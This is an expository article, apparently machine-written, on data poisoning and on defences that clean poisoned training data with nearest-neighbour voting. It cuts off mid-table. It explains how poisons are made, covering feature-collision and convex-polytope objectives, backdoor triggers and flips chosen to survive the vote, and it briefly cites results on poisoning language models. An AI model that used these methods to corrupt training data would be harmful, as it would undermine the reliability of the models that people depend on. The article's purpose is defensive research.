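# Cleaning Poisoned Training Data with Nearest Neighbours and Generative Adversarial Networks

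## What poisoned data looks like and what a cleaning step can see

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes a model's training data so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants. A poison is a single training example that the attacker has added or altered. The attack is feasible because developers rarely produce all their own data. They scrape it from the web, buy it, or pay strangers to label it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection just by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

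One defence is to clean the data before training on it. Some cleaning methods compare each example's label with the labels of similar examples. Others use generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks trained against each other, to judge or repair examples. Both kinds have very little information for identifying the poisoned examples.

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of 50,000 small training images, each labelled with one of ten classes, including airplane and frog. A simple model for telling these two classes apart gives each photograph x the score θ·x, where θ holds the numbers that training adjusts. It predicts "frog" when the score is positive and "airplane" when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss. A common choice of loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(θ·x)), where y is +1 for the label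 "frog" and −1 for "airplane".

An obvious airplane with a score of −4 and the right label has a loss of zero. Changing its label to "frog" raises the loss to 5. Training can now lower the total loss by tilting the boundary towards that one photograph, even if a few genuine airplanes close to the boundary end up on the wrong side, since each of those adds little more than 1. The further a mislabelled example lies from the boundary, the more strongly it pulls the boundary towards it. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that commonly uses this loss, in which one well-placed poisoned example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

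The greater flexibility of deep networks does not protect them from poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels, so ordinary training does not separate wrong labels from right ones. A large majority of clean data also gives little protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed almost the same as the dataset grew.

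### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, sort attacks by what the attacker alters in the training data: the labels, the inputs, or both. A backdoor attacker needs access to the test input as well. The standard cases look like this:

| Attack | Training label | Training input | Test input | In the airplane and frog set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
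| Label flipping | Changed | Untouched | Untouched | An airplane photograph now carries the label "frog" |
| Clean-label poisoning | Untouched | Slightly altered | Untouched | A faintly altered frog photograph keeps its correct label, "frog" |
| Backdoor | Usually changed | Carries a trigger | Carries the trigger | An airplane with a small square in one corner carries the label "frog"; later, any photograph with the square comes out as "frog" |

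Label flipping requires less of the attacker than other kinds of poisoning. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) trained linear classifiers on 100 examples from each of three datasets and flipped labels one at a time, always choosing the flip that did the most harm on a separate set of examples. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten digits. Random flips do less damage than these worst-case attacks, in which the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm.

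Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can't control the labels, for instance because a human reviewer assigns them. The attacker posts an altered frog photograph online, a scraper collects it, and a reviewer correctly labels it "frog". The purpose is to make the model misclassify one particular airplane, the target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In one test, on photographs of dogs and fish, they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network and added a single poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. This setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the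 poison. When the team retrained every layer of a network on CIFAR-10, using several pairs of classes including frog poisons with airplane targets, they needed about 50 poisons and succeeded at best 60% of the time.

In a backdoor attack, the model learns to associate a trigger with a class. The trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, or a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses. Backdoors do not always fit the table's columns. Some leave every label correct. Others change only labels, so a defender who inspects the training images will find no trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies one such attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10. After FLIP changes 3% of the labels, the trained model assigns 99.7% of triggered test images from one class to the class the attacker chose.

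Some attackers want a general loss of accuracy, which makes the model useless to everyone. Others want one chosen error, such as misreading a single airplane or misreading any input that contains the trigger, while the model otherwise works normally. Label flipping can serve either aim, depending on which labels the attacker picks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that routine performance monitoring usually reveals a general loss of accuracy. Such monitoring does not usually reveal a chosen error. In the dog and fish experiment, overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points, too little to notice.

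Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting examples with changed labels and did better than the automatic methods tested, though people still missed many. When the input was altered but the label was correct, people did about as well as chance, because an altered image of a frog labelled "frog" still looks correctly labelled.

### Discarding, relabelling, repairing

Sanitisation means removing, relabelling or repairing suspicious examples before training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines it more narrowly as removal, but relabelling and repair are equally part of the practice. If a photograph of an airplane is labelled "frog", a defender can remove it or change the label back to "airplane". If the attacker has tampered with the pixels, the defender can also try to restore the image.

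Most methods that discard examples follow the same procedure, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe in general form in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A function s(x, y) scores how anomalous each example is, where x is the input and y is the label. The defender picks a threshold τ for each class, keeps the examples with s(x, y) < τ, and trains on those. A typical rule discards the most anomalous 5% of every class. The methods differ mainly in how they compute s.

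Whatever score it uses, the cleaning step can miss a poison or discard a clean example (a false removal). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false removals. Because clean examples far outnumber poisons, even a low rate of false removal can discard more clean examples than poisons. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are poisons. A filter that catches all 500 and wrongly flags only 2% of the clean images still discards 990 clean ones, about two for every poison.

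The genuine frogs that an anomaly filter wrongly removes will tend to be the unusual ones, and models need rare examples like these. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that many features important for accuracy on new data appear in only a few training examples.

Relabelling and repair can also damage clean data. A method that corrects labels will sometimes change a right one, especially where two classes overlap, and Paudice and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly when they ran their relabelling on clean data. A repair step can blur a clean image. Han and colleagues therefore want a defence to stop the attack, keep accuracy near what clean data would have given, and remove few examples. A defence that discarded nearly all the data would meet only the first requirement.

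Many defences rely on a trusted set, a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean, to set a threshold or to learn what clean data looks like. Its size varies widely. Han and colleagues list defences that assume 100 trusted examples, several that assume 1,000, and one, De-Pois, that by default assumes 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Checking that many images properly takes a lot of work, and a quick look is almost useless against clean-label poison.

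The purity of the trusted set matters even more than its size. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned examples when it learned from 100 clean ones. When they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned example, the detector caught only 3.11%, while random guessing would have caught half. So a defender who picks a trusted set by eye from the same source as the untrusted data may include a poisoned example that makes the detector fail.

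### Similarity in a network's terms

Both kinds of cleaning method need a way to measure how similar two examples are. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because two photographs of the same airplane, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ more pixel by pixel than photographs of an airplane and a frog against the same grey background.

Researchers therefore usually compare images in feature space: the vectors a trained network computes for its inputs, usually in its second-to-last layer. If f(x) is the vector for image x, with d entries, the Euclidean distance between two images is

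‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ = √[(f₁(x) − f₁(x′))² + … + (f_d(x) − f_d(x′))²].

This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to d. The network that Shafahi and colleagues used for the airplanes and frogs had 193 entries in this layer, and the one in the dog and fish experiment had 2,048.

Examples of one class tend to cluster in this space because the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The network therefore classifies well only if its earlier layers have already moved the frogs to one side and the airplanes to the other. In practice the groups are often compact. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* that a poison's nearest neighbours usually came from just two classes, the one on its label and the one the attacker was aiming at.

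Distances in a network's feature space can mislead for two reasons. First, Han and colleagues observe that standard training rewards a network for making classes separable by a flat boundary, which is a weaker property than placing similar examples close together. Two frogs can both lie on the correct side of the boundary and still be far apart. Second, if the defender trains the network on the poisoned data, the poison changes these distances, because the network fits the false labels along with the true ones. Dey and Islam describe how flipped examples then drift towards the class their false label names.

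In a feature space that the attacker has not distorted in this way, flipped and clean-label poisons both stand out because their labels differ from those of their neighbours. An airplane relabelled "frog" still lies among other airplanes. A clean-label poison might be a correctly labelled frog that also lies among airplanes, because the attacker has adjusted its pixels until its feature vector is close to that of the target airplane. Relabelling each image to match its neighbours would correct the flipped airplane but mislabel the frog as "airplane".

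### Why every cleaning method needs an assumption

In the setting Dey and Islam study, the defender sees only the training images and their labels, with no list of poisoned images, no trusted set, no description of the trigger, and no sign that anyone has attacked. Can this defender detect poison in general?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. They pasted realistic hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a test image. A cat in a hat is a legitimate training image, and a detector that flagged it would have to flag every other unusual but innocent feature. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a picture of something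 else makes models more likely to answer "deer". Every defence must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack, whether or not its designers say so.

Poisoned data as a whole must differ from clean data, since otherwise it would not change the model, and this is the usual justification for looking for anomalies. But a filter judges examples one by one. A particularly harmful label flip, deep in the territory of the other class, is easy to see. However, Koh and colleagues designed poisons that each looked normal to five common anomaly detectors, partly by placing them close together so that each had similar neighbours. Adding 3% of such poison raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% with the detectors running. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased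 every sample.

The two families of cleaning methods rely on different signs of poisoning. Nearest-neighbour methods assume that a poisoned example has a different label from the examples around it. They need a space in which nearby examples are similar, and clean examples must outnumber poisoned ones in each neighbourhood, whatever the proportion in the whole dataset.

GAN-based methods assume that poison fits poorly with a learned distribution. A model learns what airplanes and frogs look like from examples presumed clean, and the defender distrusts whatever the model scores as untypical. De-Pois is one such method, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes its core as a companion model trained on clean samples. The approach depends on those samples being clean and on what the model has learned. An airplane photo whose label has been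 flipped to "frog" is still a typical photo, so detecting the flip requires a model of images together with their labels, not of images alone.

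## Correcting labels by a vote of the nearest neighbours

Checking an example's label against its neighbours' labels is an older idea than data poisoning. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, wanted to improve a classifier that gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. One mislabelled training example makes such a classifier err on every new example that falls closest to it. Wilson therefore first compared each training example with its K nearest neighbours and deleted it if its label differed from their most common label. In a test problem with two slightly overlapping bell curves and a very large dataset, this editing with K = 3 gave an error only about 10% above the lowest that any rule could achieve.

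Researchers still use this rule almost unchanged. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), it flagged about 27% of the apps in a dataset whether k was 5, 10, 20 or 50. Although the rate was steady, some of the flagged labels may be correct, because a correctly labelled app can also differ from its neighbours.

### The relabelling rule

Paudice and colleagues turned Wilson's comparison into a defence against label flipping, with relabelling in place of deletion. The defender chooses a number of neighbours k and a threshold η between 0.5 and 1, then does the following for every training example:

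1. Find the k nearest other training examples by Euclidean distance.
2. Take the neighbour vote, which is the most common label among those k, and work out the share of the k that carry it.
3. If the share is at least η, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the whole pass until no label changes.

Suppose an attacker has labelled an airplane photograph "frog" and k is 5. If four of its neighbours are labelled "airplane" and one is labelled "frog", the winning share is 4/5 = 0.8. The rule then changes the label back to "airplane" if η = 0.5, but leaves it as "frog" if η = 0.9. With two classes, the winning share among five neighbours can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so η = 0.9 requires a unanimous vote and η = 0.5 a simple majority.

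### Why a vote corrects scattered flips

Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels at random, and consider a region of the data where every photograph really shows an airplane. Each neighbour then has a wrong label with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With k = 9, the majority is wrong only if at least five of the nine neighbours have flipped labels:

P(wrong majority) = Σ C(9, i) · 0.2ⁱ · 0.8⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 5, …, 9, ≈ 0.02.

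When 20% of the labels are wrong, a vote of the nine nearest neighbours is wrong about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% for k = 3 and 0.4% for k = 15. The advantage shrinks fast as flips become more common. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a vote of nine is wrong 27% of the time.

Wilson used a binomial sum of this kind in his analysis. He justified it by proving that an example's nearest neighbours converge to it as the dataset grows, so their labels behave like repeated draws at the same point. In a small dataset, the neighbours are further away, and some may truly belong to another class.

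The same arithmetic shows what the threshold does. Suppose the airplane region holds 10,000 photographs, of which 2,000 have flipped labels, and k is 9:

| η | Neighbours that must agree | Flipped labels corrected | Right labels overturned | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 9 | 98% | 2% | about 200 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% | about 530 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 9 | 13% | almost none | about 1,730 |

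A high threshold protects correct labels but leaves most flipped labels in place. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, nine neighbours rarely all agree, even in a region that contains only airplanes.

### The test against worst-case flips

Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on their breast cancer, spam and handwritten digit tasks, each with two classes. They randomly split the data for each task ten times, using 100 examples to train a linear classifier, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. They set η to 0.5 and picked the k that worked best on the validation examples, which the attacker could not tamper with.

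Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by up to 6.0 without the defence. With the defence, the error after the same flips was close to the error on clean data for the breast cancer and spam datasets, and very slightly higher for the digits dataset.

The defence did so well partly because the attack flipped the labels that would do the most harm. The examples with those labels lie deep among correctly labelled examples of their true class, where the vote is most reliable. The attack was not designed to account for the defence.

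On the breast cancer data, the team also varied k and η. Larger values of k worked better when the attacker had flipped many labels, and smaller ones were slightly better with few flips or none. η mattered more. Large values corrected too few labels to help much against the attack, while small values slightly reduced accuracy on clean data.

The trusted set in this experiment was as large as the training set. A defender with 100 clean examples could train on those and ignore the suspect data, but Paudice and colleagues did not test whether relabelling would work better than that. Later work on larger datasets made this kind of comparison.

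### Where the classes overlap

When the vote is wrong about a clean example, discarding it loses only that example, but relabelling it adds a wrong label to the training data that came from the defence rather than the attacker.

In a region of blurry photographs where the two classes overlap, 70% might show airplanes and 30% frogs, all correctly labelled. A vote of nine neighbours would be "airplane" about 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 photographs, relabelling would mislabel about 270 frogs as airplanes and about 70 airplanes as frogs. Discarding the photographs whose labels disagree with the vote would remove the same 340. Every remaining label would be right, but only about 30 of the 300 frogs would be left.

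Paudice and colleagues expected little harm from such errors, because relabelling should affect a similar fraction of each class. Frogs will be in the majority in other regions of the data, and the mistakes there will go the other way. That argument is weaker when one class is rare, since a rare class may be outnumbered wherever it overlaps with another. A class with 20 examples can never be the majority among 50 neighbours. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) addresses this by setting k to the square root of the size of the example's class, which gives 10 neighbours for a class of 100 and about 71 for a class of 5,000.

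### Voting in learned features

The 2018 experiment measured distances between raw inputs to find the neighbours that vote, while most later work measures them in the feature space of a trained network. Much of this later work concerns label noise, meaning mistakes by annotators and automatic labelling systems, with no attacker involved.

Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, applied Wilson's deletion rule to deep networks. They trained a preliminary network on all the data, including the wrong labels, and represented each example by the network's raw class scores. They then discarded every example whose label differed from the vote of its k nearest neighbours (k = 500 for image datasets) and trained a new network on the rest.

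Their experiments include the comparison missing from the 2018 work. On CIFAR-10, with a trusted set of 5% of the data and random errors in the other labels, they added up the test error over a range of noise rates. Neighbour filtering gave the lowest total, 5.0, compared with 6.7 for training on everything and 7.0 for training only on the trusted examples. The results changed little over a wide range of k.

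Filtering did less well on CIFAR-10 when all the mislabelled examples of a class had the same wrong label. Bahri and colleagues found this unsurprising, because wrong labels are harder to outvote when they match.

They also proved a guarantee for two classes. Let S be the smallest distance between any two mislabelled examples, n the number of clean examples and D the number of dimensions. Away from the decision boundary, and with high probability, the vote disagrees with a label exactly when that label is the less likely one for its input, provided that

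a · log n ≤ k ≤ b · n · min(S^D, c),

where a, b and c are constants that depend on the data and on how clear-cut the labels are. The lower limit ensures enough votes to average out chance. The upper limit keeps each neighbourhood too small to hold many mislabelled examples. The guarantee concerns likely labels rather than true ones, so the correctly labelled frogs in a region of mostly airplanes would still go.

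Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, took features from networks trained without the suspect labels, so that wrong labels would not distort the distances. Some of these networks were trained on images alone, and another, CLIP, was trained on images paired with text. The researchers set k to 10, repeated the vote on 21 randomly altered versions of the images, and flagged a label if it lost more than half of the votes.

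They tested this on CIFAR-10 labels from paid online workers, about 16% of which were wrong. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that were wrong with the share of wrong labels that were flagged; a perfect score is 100. A vote of the nearest neighbours, found using features learned from the images alone, scored 82. Their own reconstruction of Bahri and colleagues' method, whose detailed code was not public, scored 56.

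Feature quality had a large effect. Zhu and colleagues measured how often an image and its ten nearest neighbours all truly belonged to one class, and compared this with F1 on the same human errors, using a variant that ranks the labels by suspicion:

| Source of the features | Neighbourhoods of one true class | F1 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels | 99% | 98 |
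| CLIP | 64% | 87 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 48% | 80 |
| Network trained on images from CIFAR-100, without labels | 19% | 60 |

The first row is an ideal that no defender can reach, because it requires all the clean labels, and a defender who had them would not need to correct any. The other rows show that a general-purpose network can work well, though not every network does.

Imperfect features also limit how large k should be. The 2% calculation assumed a pure region, and a wider neighbourhood is less likely to be pure. For two classes, Zhu and colleagues put a lower bound on the chance of a correct vote by multiplying the probability that the neighbourhood is pure by the probability that the majority is right in a pure neighbourhood. Increasing k lowers the first probability and raises the second. With 40% of labels wrong, going from 5 neighbours to 20 multiplies the second probability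 by about 1.5. If 80% of neighbourhoods of 5 are pure, the larger k improves the bound only if more than 53% of neighbourhoods of 20 are pure.

More recent papers disagree about whether features from a network trained on wrong labels are still usable. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, found that mislabelled texts often stayed closer to their true class than to other classes in such a network, at least when about 5–10% of labels were wrong. They used the version of the network that did best on validation data, which is often not the last one. Tran and Yong (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, studied networks that had already fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, estimates based on these networks' predictions or feature margins recovered at most 6% of the true amount of noise. Their own method, which uses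 gradients (how each example would change the network's weights), recovered 54–96%. This result is a reason to take features from early in training or from a network that never saw the labels, although it concerns feature margins rather than neighbour votes. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), which identifies radio transmitters by their signals, uses a network that never saw the labels.

Neighbour voting now has many competitors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detectors that track a network's predictions during training and found that none was best in every setting. It excluded methods that rely on outside networks, so it does not show how voting in CLIP features would compare. Some newer systems combine the vote with other signals. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses a vote of 15 neighbours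 alongside seven other detectors.

### Relabelling and discarding compared

Relabelling can leave a dataset with more wrong labels than it started with. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that replaces suspicious labels with the neighbours' majority label. They concentrated the errors on particular inputs to imitate how people mislabel ambiguous examples. The tool reduced the share of wrong labels from 20% to 8% on CIFAR-10. But it raised the share from 20% to 33% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and from 20% to 43% on a two-class set of computer programs.

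CIFAR-100 may be harder because its images are less often surrounded by images of the same class. Zhu and colleagues found that, even in CLIP features, only 20% of CIFAR-100 images shared a class with all ten of their nearest neighbours, compared with 64% for CIFAR-10.

Nguyen and colleagues use the vote more cautiously in their own method, Relabeler. They trust a label that agrees with its neighbours but treat disagreement only as grounds for suspicion. A classifier trained on the trusted examples then checks the suspicious ones and clears those whose labels match its prediction. For the rest, the method picks the label y that maximizes

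P(y | x) · P(ỹ | x, y),

where x is the input and ỹ the label it arrived with. The first factor is how well y fits the input. The second is how likely an example of class y is to end up with the label ỹ. An image that looks slightly more like a truck than a car may still become a "car" if the label it arrived with is a common mistake for cars and a rare one for trucks. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, Relabeler left 7% wrong and the simple vote left 25%. On CIFAR-100 and the computer programs at 20% noise, it still left about 20% wrong, so it changed the labels without a net gain.

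Dang and colleagues compared discarding and relabelling directly, on search-result snippets in eight categories and film reviews in two. They looked up each training text's most similar neighbours in a separate validation set and treated the 20% of texts with the least neighbour support as suspicious. They then either discarded these or relabelled those for which more than 80% of the neighbours agreed on a label. The flips were random, followed a fixed rule from one class to another, or fell on tightly clustered examples to imitate poisoning. Test accuracy after retraining, in per cent, was:

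| Data and flips | No cleaning | Discarded | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, random | 88.6 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| Snippets, class to class | 82.5 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| Snippets, clustered | 79.4 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| Reviews, random | 89.9 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Reviews, class to class | 89.4 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Reviews, clustered | 86.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 |

Discarding helped in all six cases. Relabelling helped in three and hurt in three, although it gave the largest single gain, on the clustered snippets. The evidence is limited to two datasets, but it favours discarding as the safer default.

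The case for relabelling is stronger when so many labels are wrong that discarding those examples would leave too little data. *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (2026) reports that on Cora, a standard dataset of linked items, relabelling and discarding performed about equally at low noise, but relabelling did significantly better at high noise. The new labels came from a network trained on the examples judged clean, not from a direct vote.

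*Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) describes a compromise that mixes the original label with the neighbours' prediction. An example with a suspicious "frog" label might count as 30% frog and 70% airplane in training, so a mistaken correction does less damage than if the label were replaced entirely.

### Why random mistakes are easier than an attack

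A vote of the nearest neighbours corrects random errors more easily than errors that all give a class the same wrong label. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong. If the errors are random, then among neighbours that truly belong to one class, the right label holds 60% of the vote on average and each wrong label only about 4%. If the wrong labels in a class are all the same, that label holds 40%, and a small sample of neighbours will often give it the majority. An attacker who wants a model to classify airplanes as frogs has good reason to use a single wrong label. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which started with 40% of labels wrong, the simple vote left 10% wrong when the errors were random and 26% when they followed a pattern like this.

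An attacker can also concentrate a small number of flipped labels in one region, where they can outnumber the correct ones. Random flips rarely do so in any one neighbourhood. When Dang and colleagues flipped 5% of the snippet labels, detection accuracy was 85% for random flips and 48% for clustered ones.

Detection scores such as F1 give every missed label the same weight. That is reasonable for random errors, which shift the decision boundary in many directions and partly cancel out. But an attacker's flips can all shift it the same way, so a cleaning step that catches most of them may still leave enough to cause the error the attacker wants.

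Unlike an annotator who makes mistakes, an attacker can adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows k, η and the feature space can run the vote in advance and submit only the flipped labels that it would leave unchanged. Paudice and colleagues did not study attackers who try to avoid detection or who coordinate their flips, and left them to future work.

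## Discarding examples that disagree with their neighbours in a network's feature space

A clean-label poison carries the right label but usually lies among examples of another class in a trained network's feature space. Peri and colleagues use this mismatch in a defence called deep k-NN, which discards every training example whose label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. The work first appeared as Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2019), *Strong Baseline Defenses Against Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks*, and Peri and colleagues published the final version at a computer vision workshop in 2020.

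Wilson's 1972 rule discarded examples that disagreed with their neighbours, comparing raw inputs. Bahri and colleagues applied the rule to annotators' mistakes, using learned features instead. An attacker's poisons are harder for their neighbours to outvote than scattered mistakes, because they cluster around a single target.

### Another method with the same name

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already used the name for a method that checks the inputs to a trained model. For each new image, the method finds the nearest training images (75 in the experiments) at every layer of the network and counts how many have a label other than the proposed one. The proposed label's credibility is the share of ordinary held-out images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. On distorted images, or images of classes absent from the training data, credibility stayed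 below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

The 2018 method assumes that the training data are reliable and tests the input. The 2019 defence by Peri and colleagues tests the training data before any model learns from them. Findings about one method therefore do not apply to the other. For example, Sitawarin (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, cut the 2018 method's accuracy from 98.83% to zero by altering test images, which the 2019 defence never examines.

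### How a correctly labelled frog comes to lie among airplanes

Peri and colleagues tested their defence on two clean-label attacks. One is feature collision, the method behind the poison frogs of Shafahi and colleagues. For a target airplane t and an ordinary frog b, called the base image, the poison p is the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

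The first term is the squared distance between the candidate and the airplane in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the candidate and the original frog in pixels. β sets the balance between them, so a larger β keeps the picture closer to the frog but leaves its features further from the airplane's.

The attacker starts from the frog and alternates two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most reduces the feature distance. The second moves the pixels partway back towards the frog. In the airplane and frog experiment, Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 12,000 times with β = 0.1. For dogs and fish, they stopped early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space, the smallest distance between any two training images.

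Both terms can be small at once because pixel changes that a person hardly notices can greatly change a network's features. A person still sees a frog, but a network that has not trained on the image computes features typical of an airplane and would classify it as one. Training on the poison then has to move its features to the frog side, and this may also move the features of the target airplane, which are almost the same.

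If every layer can change, the network can also fit the poison by adjusting its early layers. Shafahi and colleagues found that this moved a single poison back among the frogs while the target stayed among the airplanes, so the attack failed. To overcome this, they blended the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each of about 50 different base images. The network could no longer separate the target from all of them, and training moved the target in among the frogs.

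Feature collision has another weakness for the attacker, which is that it depends on knowing f. A poison that collides with the target in one network may miss it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019; a different team from the Zhu, Dong and Liu of the label-noise work) loosens the collision requirement with a convex polytope attack, in which the poisons surround the target instead of landing on it. The target should lie on the line segment between two poisons, inside the triangle formed by three, and so on for larger groups.

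This works because a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network, assigns each class a convex region, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in it. A linear classifier that fits all the poisons, which are labelled "ship", must therefore also label a target surrounded by them "ship". Zhu, Huang and colleagues also proved the converse. If the target's feature vector is not a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, some linear classifier fits every poison and still classifies the target correctly.

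The attacker can't see the victim's network, so the team optimized five poisons at once against 18 substitute networks of six designs, then tried to use them to make eight victim networks misclassify frogs as ships. Feature collision, adapted to use many substitutes, never succeeded more than half the time against any victim. The convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victims.

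In feature collision, the attacker places the poison next to the target in feature space, and so usually among examples of the target's class. Convex polytope poisons can instead surround the target from far away, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues list among the attack's advantages. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether these poisons disagree with their neighbours. Peri and colleagues found that they did. In a plot of one network's feature space, the ship poisons lay close around the target frog, and the vote flagged all of them.

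### The discarding rule

Deep k-NN needs a network f that can supply features. The defender then does the following:

1. Compute f(x) for every example in the training set.
2. For each example, find the k nearest examples by Euclidean distance between these vectors.
3. Take the neighbour vote among those k.
4. Keep the example if its own label has the most votes, or ties for the most. Otherwise discard it.

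The defender trains the final model on the remaining examples. All the votes use the original dataset, so discarding one example does not affect whether another is kept.

Unlike the relabelling rule of Paudice and colleagues, deep k-NN has no threshold η, so k is the only number to choose. Discarding also suits clean-label poison better, because it removes only one correctly labelled frog image out of thousands, whereas relabelling would give that image a wrong label.

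### How many neighbours it takes to outvote the poisons

Suppose the attacker has placed n poisons around one target, all with the same label. From the position of any one poison, at most n − 1 of its neighbours are fellow poisons. If the other k − (n − 1) neighbours all belong to the target's class, they win the vote when

k − (n − 1) > n − 1, which means k > 2(n − 1).

The convex polytope attack used n = 5 ship poisons around a frog. Each poison then has at most four fellow poisons nearby, and the vote goes as follows:

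| k | Votes for "ship" | Votes for "frog" | Verdict on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Kept, because the labels tie |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Discarded |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | Discarded |
| 50 | 4 | 46 | Discarded |

Peri and colleagues state a slightly stricter rule, k > 2n, which requires at least 11 neighbours instead of 9 for five poisons. The rules differ in whether an example votes on itself. Their pseudocode defines the neighbours as the k training points nearest to the example, which, taken literally, include the example itself at distance zero. A group of n poisons then has n votes, so the condition for outvoting them is k > 2n. However, their worked illustration uses two poisons and k = 3, which satisfies only the looser rule. The difference is negligible for the large values of k that they recommend.

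The assumption that all the other neighbours belong to the target's class matters more. If the nine neighbours are four ships, three frogs and two birds, "ship" wins with fewer than half the votes and the poison stays in the training set. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen but did not see it, because the target's class usually held the majority.

The target's class must also have enough members to outvote the poisons. If a poison has four other poisons among its neighbours, it takes at least five frogs to outvote them. In general, with n poisons, no value of k is large enough if the class has fewer than n examples. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a later attack, tested the defence again, and its results support the requirements on both k and class size. The defence caught every poison once k was about twice the number of poisons, but missed most of them when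 they outnumbered the target's class.

### The test against feature collision

For the first experiment, Peri and colleagues followed the setup that Shafahi and colleagues had used for networks in which every layer can change during training. They trained a small convolutional network, a modified AlexNet, on clean CIFAR-10 images and then crafted 16 sets of 50 poisons. Each poison started from a random image of the base class with a faint copy of the target blended in. The defence filtered the clean images and the poisons together, and the network trained for another 10 passes over what was left.

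They counted only collections that had worked against an undefended network, so the attack's success rate without a defence was 100% by construction. They compared deep k-NN with three other ways of choosing what to discard. The first removes the examples of each class that lie furthest from the class's average feature vector. The second, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), draws a boundary around most of each class and removes what falls outside. The third, random removal, served as a control.

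| Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
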